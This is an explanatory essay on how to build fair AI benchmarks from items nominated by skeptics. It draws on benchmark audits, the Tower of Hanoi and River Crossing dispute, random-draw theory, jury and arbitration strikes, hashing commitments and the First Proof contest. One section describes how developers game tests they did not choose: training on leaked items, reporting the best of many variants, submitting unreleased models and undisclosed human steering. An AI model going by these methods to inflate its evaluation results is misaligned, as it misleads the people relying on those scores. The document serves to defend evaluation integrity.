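The most thorough audit came from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with two outside teams of experts, several AI models and their own staff. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the share of correct answer keys was higher than the 27 percent of questions accepted as released.

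Their test results allow a better estimate. On text items where they had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. On all text items, it rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent. Only the changed items should have contributed to the second rise, so they must make up about 10/38 of the total, or roughly a quarter. Most of the other models' scores give the same estimate. Alibaba has an interest in the result, but its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so the repairs do not seem to have favored it.

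An error rate of this size matters a great deal to anyone using the exam to show what models cannot do. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a Yale-led audit that cut the exam's text-only physics questions from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. The way the auditors chose which questions to check exaggerates this rise somewhat, for reasons that bear on who should hold the veto. Still, part of the large apparent gap between the model and expert physicists came from flaws in the test.

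### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which describes a test designed to expose the limits of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually harder. A simulator checked every move, so there was no answer key that could contain errors. The models' accuracy eventually collapsed to near zero on all four puzzles.

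One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a boat that holds only a few people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for two with two or three pairs, and a boat for three with more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across, so the puzzle has no solution with six or more. A model that correctly replied that the task was impossible in those cases could not have earned a point.

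A fairness check would have caught this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the same puzzle and gives 2^(2n+1) as the number of ways to arrange n pairs of people and the boat. For six pairs that is 8,192 arrangements, which an ordinary computer can search completely in a moment.

The second objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out the moves, and Claude and DeepSeek could produce at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so even a model that could compute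 every move could not print the answer for 13 disks. The comment's first version also had an error, giving 5 tokens per move in the text but using 10 in the formulas.

These objections undermine the results on the largest puzzles, but not the whole finding. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models used fewer tokens as they approached the point of collapse, and stopped well short of the token limit. A model might do that because the full answer would be impossibly long, but this can't explain trouble with smaller stacks. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the Hanoi test with models working in short stages, they still had trouble at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. On River Crossing, by contrast, the models handled more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions, although they had a larger boat, which makes the puzzle much easier.

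So one of the puzzles had produced false failures, while another had revealed a real weakness in models of early 2025. The dispute was also about what the test was supposed to measure. Writing out 255 moves without a mistake tests careful execution. A model that is allowed to run code can print the same moves with a short program, and someone who claims that models can "solve" the puzzle might well mean this. Nobody had settled beforehand which of these two abilities the claim referred to.

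### Making critics point to a specific error

In both disputes, critics found the flaws only after publication. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes critique-resilient benchmarking, in which critics can look for flaws in a question before it counts.

In this procedure, models both set and take the tests, and each model must answer the question it wrote. Critics may attack the question or that answer, but they must name a specific flaw that a judge can check without solving the whole problem, such as a counterexample, a step that doesn't follow, or two readings of the question that lead to different answers. They may also attack an answer as too obscure to verify, if they identify the gap. A single successful attack removes the question.

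If the question survives and its author challenges another model's answer, the two models may argue for up to five turns each, after which all the uninvolved models vote. If the vote is not unanimous, human judges decide. The judges rule only on the alleged error, so a critic that objects to a sound step loses even if the answer is wrong elsewhere. An answer therefore counts as correct when nobody has shown a specific error in it, which is weaker than proof but much easier to establish.

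The method then turns the wins and losses into ratings with the formula

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the author's strength at setting hard questions and spotting errors, and δ is the extra difficulty of the particular question. The answering model wins half the time if β equals α + δ, 73 percent of the time if β is larger by 1, and 88 percent of the time if β is larger by 2.

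The formula could be useful for skeptic-chosen tests because it makes the answerer's odds of losing equal to e^(α + δ − β). Raising α by about 1.39 multiplies those odds by 4 for every model, as a targeting factor of 4 does. Organizers could treat each human skeptic as an author, and a set of randomly drawn items as one more author. Each skeptic's targeting factor would then be e raised to the difference between that skeptic's α and the random set's α. This would be a new use of the method.

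In the experiment, eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with up to five attempts per question. Of these 352 questions, 271 survived, including all 176 from the four strongest models but only 8 of GPT-3.5's 44. Seven models answered each question, making 1,897 contests. The answering models won 1,226 and the models that wrote the questions won 671. People spent about 90 hours judging 61 disputes from the main run and 125 from trial runs and earlier attempts.

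The ratings look sensible, since they put the models in nearly the same order as three mathematics competitions did, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means identical order. Ratings calculated from some of the questions also predicted the winner on the remaining questions 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for always picking the answerer.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* offers limited evidence for its conclusion that weak judges can referee contests between strong models. It reports that the ranking barely changed when weak models replaced the human judges, but panels of models had already settled all but 44 of the challenges to answers, so the final judge could affect only about 2 percent of the contests. The panels had upheld 566 challenges and rejected only 10. A judge who upheld every challenge would have agreed with them nearly every time, so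 the experiment is a poor test of whether a weak judge can recognize a bad challenge. Bad challenges will probably be much more common in a dispute between a developer and its critics.

Some errors also went undetected. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged that 4.2 percent of the pairs were contradictory, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 percent for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 percent for pairs of the strongest models.

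The experiment covered only mathematics, where a critic can often refute a long argument by pointing to one line. The method works less well when there is no such line, for example when two lawyers disagree about whether a contract clause is reasonable. The question writers were also all models, with no public reputation to protect and no reason to keep defending a doubtful question, while a human skeptic may have both. Skeptics also have little reason to check their questions carefully if flawed ones are dropped without penalty, so the organizers would need to limit the number of nominations or charge for rejected ones.

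### Four conditions for a fair item

The disputes suggest four conditions that an item should meet before it enters the pool.

| Condition | What the skeptic supplies | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| It is inside the claim | One sentence explaining which part of the claim the item tests | A test of writing out thousands of moves, if the claim is about planning |
| A named person can solve it within a stated budget | The solver's name, the time and tools they used, and their solution | River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three |
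| It has one defensible answer | The assumptions the answer depends on, and any equivalent answers | The disputed biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam |
| The scoring is fixed beforehand | A marking rule, tested on a few right and wrong answers | Graders that reject a correct answer in a different form |

The solver in the second condition should not be the person who wrote the item. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to supply a detailed solution, but wrong answers still got in, because a writer who has misunderstood something will usually make the same mistake in the solution. The solver should also have about the same time and tools as the model. If the solver needed two days and a computer, their success doesn't show that the item is fair to a model that gets ten minutes and no tools.

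Finding a person who has solved an item unaided becomes harder as models overtake human experts. For some items, a skeptic could instead supply a solution that a computer can verify, such as a working program or a formal proof. A skeptic who can offer neither a person nor a verifiable solution has no evidence that the item is solvable.

An item can meet the "one defensible answer" condition even if its answer can be written in more than one way. Zhai and colleagues call an answer valid only if it is correct in its units and format and allows for acceptable equivalents. An open-ended task, such as repairing a program, may have thousands of good solutions. For such a task, the condition applies to the marking rule, which has to lead any two competent graders to the same verdict.

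Fixing the scoring can matter more than fixing the questions. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The answer key had √6P/18 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grading software gave the model zero. In the audited cases from three benchmarks built on public material, 148 of 152 apparent failures came from faulty grading or faulty questions.

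Safety claims need a slightly different version of the second and third conditions, because an item that tries to get a model to do something forbidden has no correct solution. The skeptic should describe beforehand what the model would have to do to fail, and explain why that would be harmful. Otherwise a skeptic could report a breach when the model had only repeated chemistry found in any school textbook. A reviewer should also confirm that failure is possible, for instance by checking that the file the model might steal exists.

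### Who should hold the veto

Whoever decides whether an item meets these conditions has considerable power over the result. A veto is stronger than a strike, because each side has a limited number of strikes, while a reviewer can reject any number of items. A veto should therefore require a reason.

A panel of specialists whom both sides accept could decide whether a nominated item is fair, since neither the developer nor the skeptics should. The panel could borrow the main rule of critique-resilient benchmarking, which is that anyone who objects to an item has to name a specific flaw, and the panel rules only on that flaw. The skeptic who wrote the item should be able to reply to the objection or repair the item. The panel should do its work before the model is run, without knowing who nominated each item. Benchmark organizers have used reviewers, rebuttals and bounties, but no group is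 publicly known to have combined all parts of this procedure for items from human skeptics.

The easiest way for a developer to abuse the review is to call difficult items ambiguous. Almost any hard question leaves something unstated, and a reviewer who can't solve it may find the complaint convincing. The number of votes needed to reject an item therefore matters. In the organizers' review of Humanity's Last Exam, the share of biology, chemistry and health questions marked as suspect would have risen from 18 to 25 percent if one expert's objection had been enough. Such a rule would greatly benefit a developer that could choose one of the reviewers.

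After a test, reviewers may recheck only the items a model failed, which is an efficient way to find mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys in a 28-question exam. But rechecking only the failures can raise a model's score even if every item is sound. Suppose a model fails 30 of 100 sound items, and reviewers mistakenly reject a quarter of the items they examine. If they examine every item, the failure rate stays at 30 percent on average. If they examine only the failures, 22.5 failures remain among 92.5 items on average, and the failure rate drops to about 24 percent.

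The audit of the exam's physics questions has this weakness. To save work, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise its score from 47.3 to about 82 percent, so the removals alone could account for the entire rise to 78.7. The experts may well have been right about every question they removed, but nobody looked for broken questions that the model had passed, and the new score doesn't show how strict the experts were.

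The same audit's results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, are more persuasive. The experts did not limit themselves to failures there. They repaired 29 problems and removed only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. Repairing a problem keeps the skeptic's idea in the test, although a careless repair can give away part of the solution.

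Some mistakes favor the model. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions UTBoost, a project that added tests to the programming benchmark SWE-Bench and exposed incorrect repairs that the benchmark had accepted. Reviewers who look only at failures will miss these mistakes. If a late review is unavoidable, they should also examine a random sample of passes, under the same rules and without knowing which items passed and which failed.

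Skeptics can also abuse the process by submitting so many doubtful items that the reviewers run out of time and let some through, or by insisting that every rejection is a cover-up. Expert time is limited. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of the 70 problems in another benchmark, CritPt, because they lacked the people and expertise to do more.

The organizers can make all of these abuses easier to detect by publishing every rejected item with the reason for its rejection, unless the item is too dangerous to release. They can also run the model on the rejected items and report that score separately. If the model fails a much larger share of the rejected items than of the accepted ones, the reviewers may have removed broken items, as they should, or items that were merely hard. The published reasons would help other specialists judge which happened.

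## Drawing the final test from the pool of nominations

Even when every item in the pool is fair, whoever picks the final test can still cherry-pick. Suppose the pool holds 200 items, the model would fail 100 of them, and the tester can run only 60. Someone who could guess the results could pick 60 items the model would fail or 60 it would pass, and nobody could object to any single item. If a computer draws the 60 at random, the model will usually fail between 24 and 36 of them.

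A random draw has weaknesses, so organizers can add three other devices: quotas, strikes, and a second set of items drawn from ordinary use. AI testers already use topic quotas and samples of ordinary use. Few if any studies have directly tested strikes or quotas per skeptic in AI evaluation, so the evidence on strikes comes from juries, arbitration and video games.

### Quotas per skeptic and per topic

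A random draw reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If one skeptic nominated 120 of the 200 items, all variations on one trick, about 36 of the 60 items drawn will test that trick. A quota per skeptic prevents this, and a quota per topic keeps small topics in the test. Without a topic quota, a topic with only five items in the pool would be missing from 16 percent of random draws.

*CoEval* (2026) describes a system that writes test items and uses quotas of this kind. It sorts items into groups by topic, difficulty and similar features. If a test has N items and S groups, each group gets at least N/S items, rounded down, so a test of 60 items on 12 topics would have at least five on each. The system also reports how many items each group received, and organizers of a skeptic-chosen test could publish the same counts.

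The drawback is that quotas change what the score means. Suppose a model fails 20 percent of a pool's 100 Python programming items and 60 percent of its 10 Rust programming items. A test with ten of each would give an average failure rate of 40 percent, although the rate for the whole pool is 24 percent. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) warns about this. To check an automated judge against human experts, the researchers drew 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly over the marks the judge had given. They point out that the results describe the judge's reliability on that sample, not its average agreement with experts on all the answers.

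People can also get around quotas. A skeptic who has used up their quota can ask friends to nominate their remaining items. A developer can argue for splitting its model's best topic into six smaller ones, each with its own quota. To prevent this, organizers should settle the list of topics before nominations open and treat near-identical items as one group, no matter who sent them.

### When to draw at random and when to choose

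A thoughtful expert could probably choose a more informative set of 60 items than a random draw would. *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) explains that experimenters so often randomize anyway because they have to convince other people.

Their model is about trials of a treatment. An experimenter decides which of N people receive the treatment, sees who succeeds and who fails, and then adopts or rejects the treatment for everyone. The audience includes people with very different beliefs, who may be able to veto the conclusion. The experimenter picks the design that maximizes

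λ × (expected success by the experimenter's own beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (expected success by the most unfavorable beliefs in the audience)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the experimenter gives to their own judgment. If λ is 1, the experimenter gains nothing from randomizing, because they can work out which assignment they would learn the most from and use it, while a random draw might produce a worse one.

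An audience changes this because any hand-picked assignment leaves some kinds of people untested with the treatment, and others untested without it. The model assumes that, for any such assignment, someone in the audience has beliefs under which the untested cases matter a great deal. Even perfect data on the tested cases would leave that person expecting a loss of at least ξ, compared with always making the right decision. A hand-picked design therefore costs the experimenter more than (1 − λ)ξ, however large the trial. A random design costs at most 1/√N, whatever the audience believes. Randomizing is certain to be better once

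1/√N < (1 − λ)ξ

Banerjee and colleagues construct an example in which ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter gives the audience half the weight, randomizing is certain to be the better choice with more than 256 participants. If the audience gets a tenth of the weight, that certainty requires more than 6,400 participants.

With few participants, deliberate choice can be better than random assignment. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, imagine a school superintendent who believes that family background determines how well children do, but has begun to wonder whether schools matter more. She can place one child in a private school and one in a public school. She will learn the most by sending a poor child to the private school and a privileged child to the public one, because her old theory predicts that the poor child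 won't do better. A coin toss might send the privileged child to the private school, and she would learn very little from the result. But suppose a second official believes that private schools don't help poor children and that public schools harm privileged ones. If the poor child does better, this official will say that the public school held the privileged child back.

The model does not cover the choice of test items, and it assumes that the participants already represent the whole population, which a skeptics' pool does not. Its thresholds therefore don't apply here, but its reasoning does. If a developer and a skeptic hand-pick 60 items together, a third party can always say that the AI's real weakness lies in what they left out. A random draw from the pool gives that critic no pattern of selection to attack. But if each item is a month-long software project and the tester can run only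 five, a random draw could easily produce five similar projects, so the two sides would do better to choose the five together.

Randomizing protects the result only if the critics accept the method before the draw. The economist Maximilian Kasy concluded that randomizing never helps, but he assumed that critics form their objections after seeing who got the treatment. Banerjee and colleagues assume that critics judge the method before the draw, which they think is more realistic because journal referees usually tolerate some bad luck in a random assignment. They concede that if people examine a particular draw, someone may well find fault with it. Both sides should therefore agree to the method in writing before the draw.

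Each side also needs to trust the computer's random draw. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, which determines the draw, so anyone who could try several seeds in private could pick the test they liked best. To prevent this, each side could hand in a sealed number, and the organizers could use the sum as the seed.

### Redrawing a lopsided sample

Sometimes a random draw is plainly unbalanced, with 25 of the 60 items on one small topic. Experimenters often deal with this by drawing again, but many don't report it, because redrawing has a bad reputation. Banerjee and colleagues show that a few redraws cost little robustness. If the experimenter makes K draws and uses the one they like best, the loss is at most

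2 × √(ln K / N)

The logarithm grows slowly, so going from 10 draws to 100 raises this limit by only 41 percent. They suggest making at most 100 draws, or N if N is smaller. With 100 draws, the best one has a better than 99 percent chance of being among the most balanced 5 percent of possible samples. They warn against setting a strict target for balance and redrawing until a sample meets it. If very few samples can meet the target, the experimenter has more or less chosen the sample by hand.

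The limit holds no matter how the experimenter chooses among the K draws. Banerjee and colleagues therefore suggest letting a reluctant partner, such as a government, pick the draw it prefers. This is less attractive for a test of 60 items. With N and K both at 60, the limit on the loss is 0.52 out of a possible 1, which guarantees very little.

A developer that could predict every result could also reduce its expected number of failures by choosing among random draws. With 60 items in each draw, it could expect about 26 failures instead of 30 if it picked from five draws, and about 22 or 23 if it picked from 60. The two sides should therefore agree on a rule for redrawing that depends only on the balance of topics and skeptics, and let a computer apply it.

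### Strikes by each side

When both sides predict results equally well, the items left after strikes can be more informative than random ones, as the theorem on selected data showed for jurors. Research on real strikes suggests that one side often predicts better than the other, and that strikes can do other damage.

Moro and Van der Linden (2021), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, compare two ways of picking a jury. In one, the attorneys see the whole list of potential jurors before striking anyone. In the other, they have to decide on each juror before seeing the next. Attorneys who see the whole list exclude extreme jurors more effectively, but this can also reduce the representation of minorities whose views differ from the majority's. In their simplest example, the court needs one juror, each side has one strike, and 10 percent of the population belongs to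 a minority whose members are all less inclined to convict than anyone in the majority. If the attorneys see three jurors and each strikes one, the juror whose inclination to convict falls between the other two serves. A minority juror serves only when at least two of the three belong to the minority, which happens 2.8 percent of the time.

The same could happen to a small topic on which the model is unusually weak. The developer would strike items on that topic first because the model is most likely to fail them, even if the developer didn't want to hide the topic. Allowing more strikes makes this worse. Organizers can protect small topics by limiting each side to a few strikes per topic.

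Strikes also leave a lot to luck. In *Down to the Last Strike*, Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) compared two groups of defendants in jury trials in a large Florida county. In one group, the attorneys used every strike, which suggests an unfavorable list of jurors. In the other, they stopped one short. Black defendants in the first group were about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted than Black defendants in the second. Attributing this gap to the draw of jurors assumes that the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, which held up when they allowed for the evidence, the charges and the attorneys' experience. They suggest that giving both sides more strikes could make verdicts depend less on the draw.

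More strikes could backfire if one side knows more than the other. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers. For much of the period, each side received a random list of ten possible arbitrators and could strike up to four. Arbitrators who favored the industry were 50 percent more likely to get the case than those who favored consumers, mainly because the firms were better at striking consumer-friendly arbitrators. They would have had no advantage if both sides had been equally well informed. Some firms keep private rankings of arbitrators to help them choose whom to strike. Using a model fitted to the data, Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers would receive $60,000 more on average if neither side had any say in the selection, and that giving both sides more strikes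 would hurt consumers.

A developer is in much the same position as those firms. It has usually run its model on thousands of similar tasks, while a skeptic may have had a few days of access or none, so giving each side ten strikes favors the developer. Consumers lost less when they hired an attorney who specialized in arbitration, so skeptics might benefit from having an experienced tester and the developer's results on similar tasks before they strike. Without that help, the organizers should allow few strikes or none.

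About 40 percent of the firms' advantage came from the arbitrators themselves. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, so in the model they lean toward the firms to avoid being struck. Skeptics who earn money only if their items reach the final test would have a similar reason to nominate milder items.

### Publishing what each side struck

The most worrying use of a strike is to hide a weakness the developer already knows about. Professional teams in the video game Counter-Strike do this openly. Before a match, the two teams take turns banning and picking from seven maps, the virtual worlds they play in. *Bandit Modeling of Map Selection in Counter-Strike* (Petri, Stanley and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams often ban maps they don't practice, and that some ban the same map in over 75 percent of their matches. Spectators rarely find out how badly these teams would play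 on the maps they ban.

Suppose 20 of the 200 items in the skeptics' pool involve programs that do several things at once, and the model fails all 20. It fails 80 of the other 180. If the developer is allowed to strike 20 items and strikes all of those, the failure rate in the pool drops from 50 to 44 percent. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the test could no longer show that the model fails every item involving such programs.

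The remedy is to treat struck items like those rejected in the fairness check, by publishing them and reporting the model's score on them separately. Here it would be 20 failures out of 20, and anyone could see what the items had in common. Readers could also recover the rate for the whole pool:

(180/200) × 44.4% + (20/200) × 100% = 50%

Strikes still serve a purpose when the struck items are scored anyway, because they determine which items count toward the agreed pass mark. The developer can't reasonably claim that the items it struck were defective, because they had already passed the fairness check. Items struck by skeptics should also be scored, since a skeptic could remove the items the model handles best.

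Developers already leave items out of tests for more ordinary reasons, and their disclosures show how useful even a count of the missing items can be. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, it reported a score of 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, after leaving out 23 that would not run on its computers. It noted that counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1 percent. Counting them all as successes would raise it to 56.7 percent. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI later tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the problem and used all 500 for later models.

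Epoch itself leaves out 16 tasks. This could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, but Epoch expects a far smaller effect because models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. Making that argument requires knowing which tasks were missing. Epoch excluded these tasks for technical reasons, and a side that strikes tasks to influence the result has a stronger duty to disclose them.

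### A second set from ordinary use

To learn how often the model fails in everyday work, the tester needs a second set, drawn at random from ordinary tasks.

OpenAI uses both kinds of set. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report, includes a set of difficult conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set "are not representative of average production traffic". A separate evaluation in the same card uses prompts that represent ordinary use of ChatGPT.

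OpenAI has also developed a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last answer, and has the new model write one instead. The share of bad answers forecasts how often the new model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI can later check this forecast against real conversations. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method clearly outperformed the alternatives, including a set of challenging prompts, for kinds of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted 92 percent of the time whether an error would become more or less common.

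The records of ordinary use are private and usually belong to the developer, so skeptics have to trust the developer to sample them fairly. OpenAI has tested a public substitute by replaying about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share. It notes that people may not share their more sensitive conversations and that AI use has changed since the collection began. An independent auditor with access to the private records could avoid both problems.

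An ordinary sample of 100 tasks also has only about a 10 percent chance of catching a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks, so a test still needs the skeptics' items.

### One estimate from two draws

Suppose a domain has 10,000 tasks, all equally common in practice. The skeptics nominate 200 of them, and these make up the pool. The tester draws 60 tasks from the pool and 100 from the other 9,800. The model fails 30 of the 60 and 4 of the 100.

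Adding these up to report 34 failures in 160 tasks, or 21 percent, would be a mistake, because that figure depends on the tester's decision to draw 60 tasks from one group and 100 from the other. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) discusses the same problem in labeling sentences that express grievances, and notes that a score from an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity".

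The solution is to weight each group by its share of all the tasks. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which N is the total number of tasks, N_g the number in group g, n_g the number tested from that group, and s_g the number failed:

overall failure rate = sum over groups of (N_g / N) × (s_g / n_g)

The pool is 2 percent of the domain, so

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.9%

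Each figure answers a different claim:

| Tasks | Failure rate | 95 percent range | Claim it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' pool | 50% | 37 to 63% | "The model can do what its critics say it can't" |
| All other tasks | 4% | 1 to 10% | "The model hardly ever fails outside the areas its critics named" |
| Whole domain | 4.9% | 2 to 11% | "The model fails fewer than 5 percent of tasks" |

The estimated overall rate of 4.9 percent is just within the limit in the last claim, but the range extends to 11 percent, so the test has not established that claim. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 ordinary tasks. Running the entire pool of nominations would barely narrow the range, while running 400 ordinary tasks, with the same failure rate, would narrow it to about 3 to 7 percent. A plain random draw of 160 tasks from the whole domain would estimate the overall rate slightly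 better than this design, but it would include only about three of the skeptics' tasks and so provide almost no evidence about the first claim.

The two draws also show how good the skeptics were at finding tasks the model fails. The odds of failure are 1 to 1 in the pool and about 1 to 19 in the whole domain, so the targeting factor is about 19. It could plausibly be below 10 or above 40, because the draw from the whole domain produced so few failures. The pool would contain about 100 failures and the rest of the domain about 390. The skeptics therefore caught about a fifth of the failures by naming 2 percent of the tasks, which is impressive, but most of the model's failures would be on tasks they did not nominate.

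The calculation works because the skeptics picked from a fixed list of tasks. If they write new items instead, nobody knows what share of ordinary work those items represent, and the overall failure rate depends on that share. It would be about 4 percent if the share were 0.1 percent, and 8.6 percent if the share were 10 percent. When the share is unknown, the tester should estimate the everyday rate from the ordinary sample alone and report the skeptics' score next to it.

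## Keeping the test secret and agreeing how the model is run and graded

Even when the test items are drawn fairly from a fair pool, the developer can distort the result if it sees the items early or controls how the model runs. An honest test can also end in a dispute if the parties haven't agreed how to grade the answers. First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, ran into most of these difficulties over three rounds in 2026.

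### How a developer can game a test it did not choose

The most direct method is to train the model on leaked items. A company can get these without stealing them, because it receives any item a tester sends to a model through its own service. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) report that they tried out their questions on Google's and OpenAI's models with data sharing switched off, but that Google would still keep the questions for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Leaks are also hard to prove afterwards. METR advises testers to look for specific evidence, such as a model quoting long stretches of an existing solution, before they throw out a high score.

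A developer can prepare for a test even if it knows only the format. Before First Proof's second round, a team based largely at ETH Zurich asked mathematicians for practice problems and received 30 within days, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. This was legitimate, and it may well have made the team's system better at proofs in general. Such preparation becomes gaming when it raises the score on one test but does little for the same kind of work elsewhere.

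Entering many variants and reporting the best is a different kind of gaming, because it works even if no variant is better than the others. If ten variants each pass half of 60 items on average, the luckiest will pass about 36. Google's entry in the first round of First Proof shows the effect. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mathematics agent Aletheia on two base models. By their count, one version solved four of the ten problems and the other five, but taking the better answer to each problem gave six. They disclosed this and noted that using experts to pick the best of several attempts offers "a potentially huge performance advantage".

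Most announcements of solutions to open problems don't disclose failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They instead fix 68 open problems in advance, run every model in the same published harness with a budget of $300 per problem, and report all the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

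Finally, a developer can submit a model that the public cannot use. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* now carries a notice that OpenAI later released a different version of o3. Although the scores were real, customers could learn little from them about the product they could buy.

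### Proving that the answers came first

Secrecy keeps the test items from the developer, but it also gives the organizers a chance to cheat. If no outsider can see the answer key, the organizers could change it after reading the model's answers. They can rule this out with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256, the usual choice). The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string.

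Before the test, the organizers put each item and its answer in a file, add a long random string and publish

commitment = H(item, answer, random string)

where H is the hash function. After the test they publish the file. Anyone can then compute the hash and check that it matches. The random string matters when the question is public and the answer is short. If the answer were just "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both versions and see which one matched.

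First Proof published encrypted answers instead. Everyone could download the encrypted file at the start, and the organizers only had to release the key, so they couldn't lose the answers or quietly withhold part of them. This is slightly weaker as proof, because some encryption methods let someone prepare a second key that decrypts the same file to a different text. Also publishing a hash of the original text prevents this. Neither method shows that the answer is correct or that nobody leaked it.

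In a skeptic-chosen test, the organizers could hash each nominated item separately, so that they can reveal the items they draw and keep the others secret for a later test. The two sides could also hash the numbers they contribute to the random draw, and both would publish their hashes before either reveals its number.

Entrants can also commit to their answers before the official ones are released. Google's team could not publish its First Proof answers before then, so it e-mailed them to the organizers at 11:07 p.m., 52 minutes before the deadline. One of the organizers, Mohammed Abouzaid, later confirmed this publicly. If the team had also published a hash of its answers when it sent them, others could have checked the timing without relying on his word.

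Letting a developer strike test items complicates secrecy, because it can't sensibly strike items it hasn't seen. The organizers can deal with this by having the developer hand over the exact model and harness before it sees the pool of items. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, outsiders have to trust that the developer is still running the same version.

### First Proof's open round

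Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* that eleven mathematicians started First Proof out of frustration that companies were announcing mathematical results without showing how they got them. On February 5, 2026, they released ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online. Anyone could try the questions for about a week. The organizers took no funding, and none of them worked or consulted for an AI company during the project. They specified no formal grading scheme and warned that the set was not yet a benchmark.

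In their own trials, the organizers gave the best public models one attempt at each question. Only the proofs for the ninth and tenth questions were correct. The answers were not entirely secret. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a proof nearly identical to the ninth question's already existed, and that an archived copy of one organizer's website contained a sketch of the first question's proof. The models still failed to complete that sketch.

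Amateurs and professionals who built harnesses around public models solved one more problem. OpenAI and Google did much better with their internal systems. OpenAI at first believed that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew the one for problem 2 and settled on "at least five". Google counted six. Together, their lists cover eight of the ten problems.

The main dispute was about human help. First Proof's rules barred people from supplying any mathematical idea or helping the model isolate the core of the problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes staff suggesting that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asking it to expand proofs after expert comments, and choosing the best of a few attempts. The blog siliconreckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, called this input "strictly against the rules". According to The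 Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts, so outsiders could not tell how much the suggestions had contributed. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

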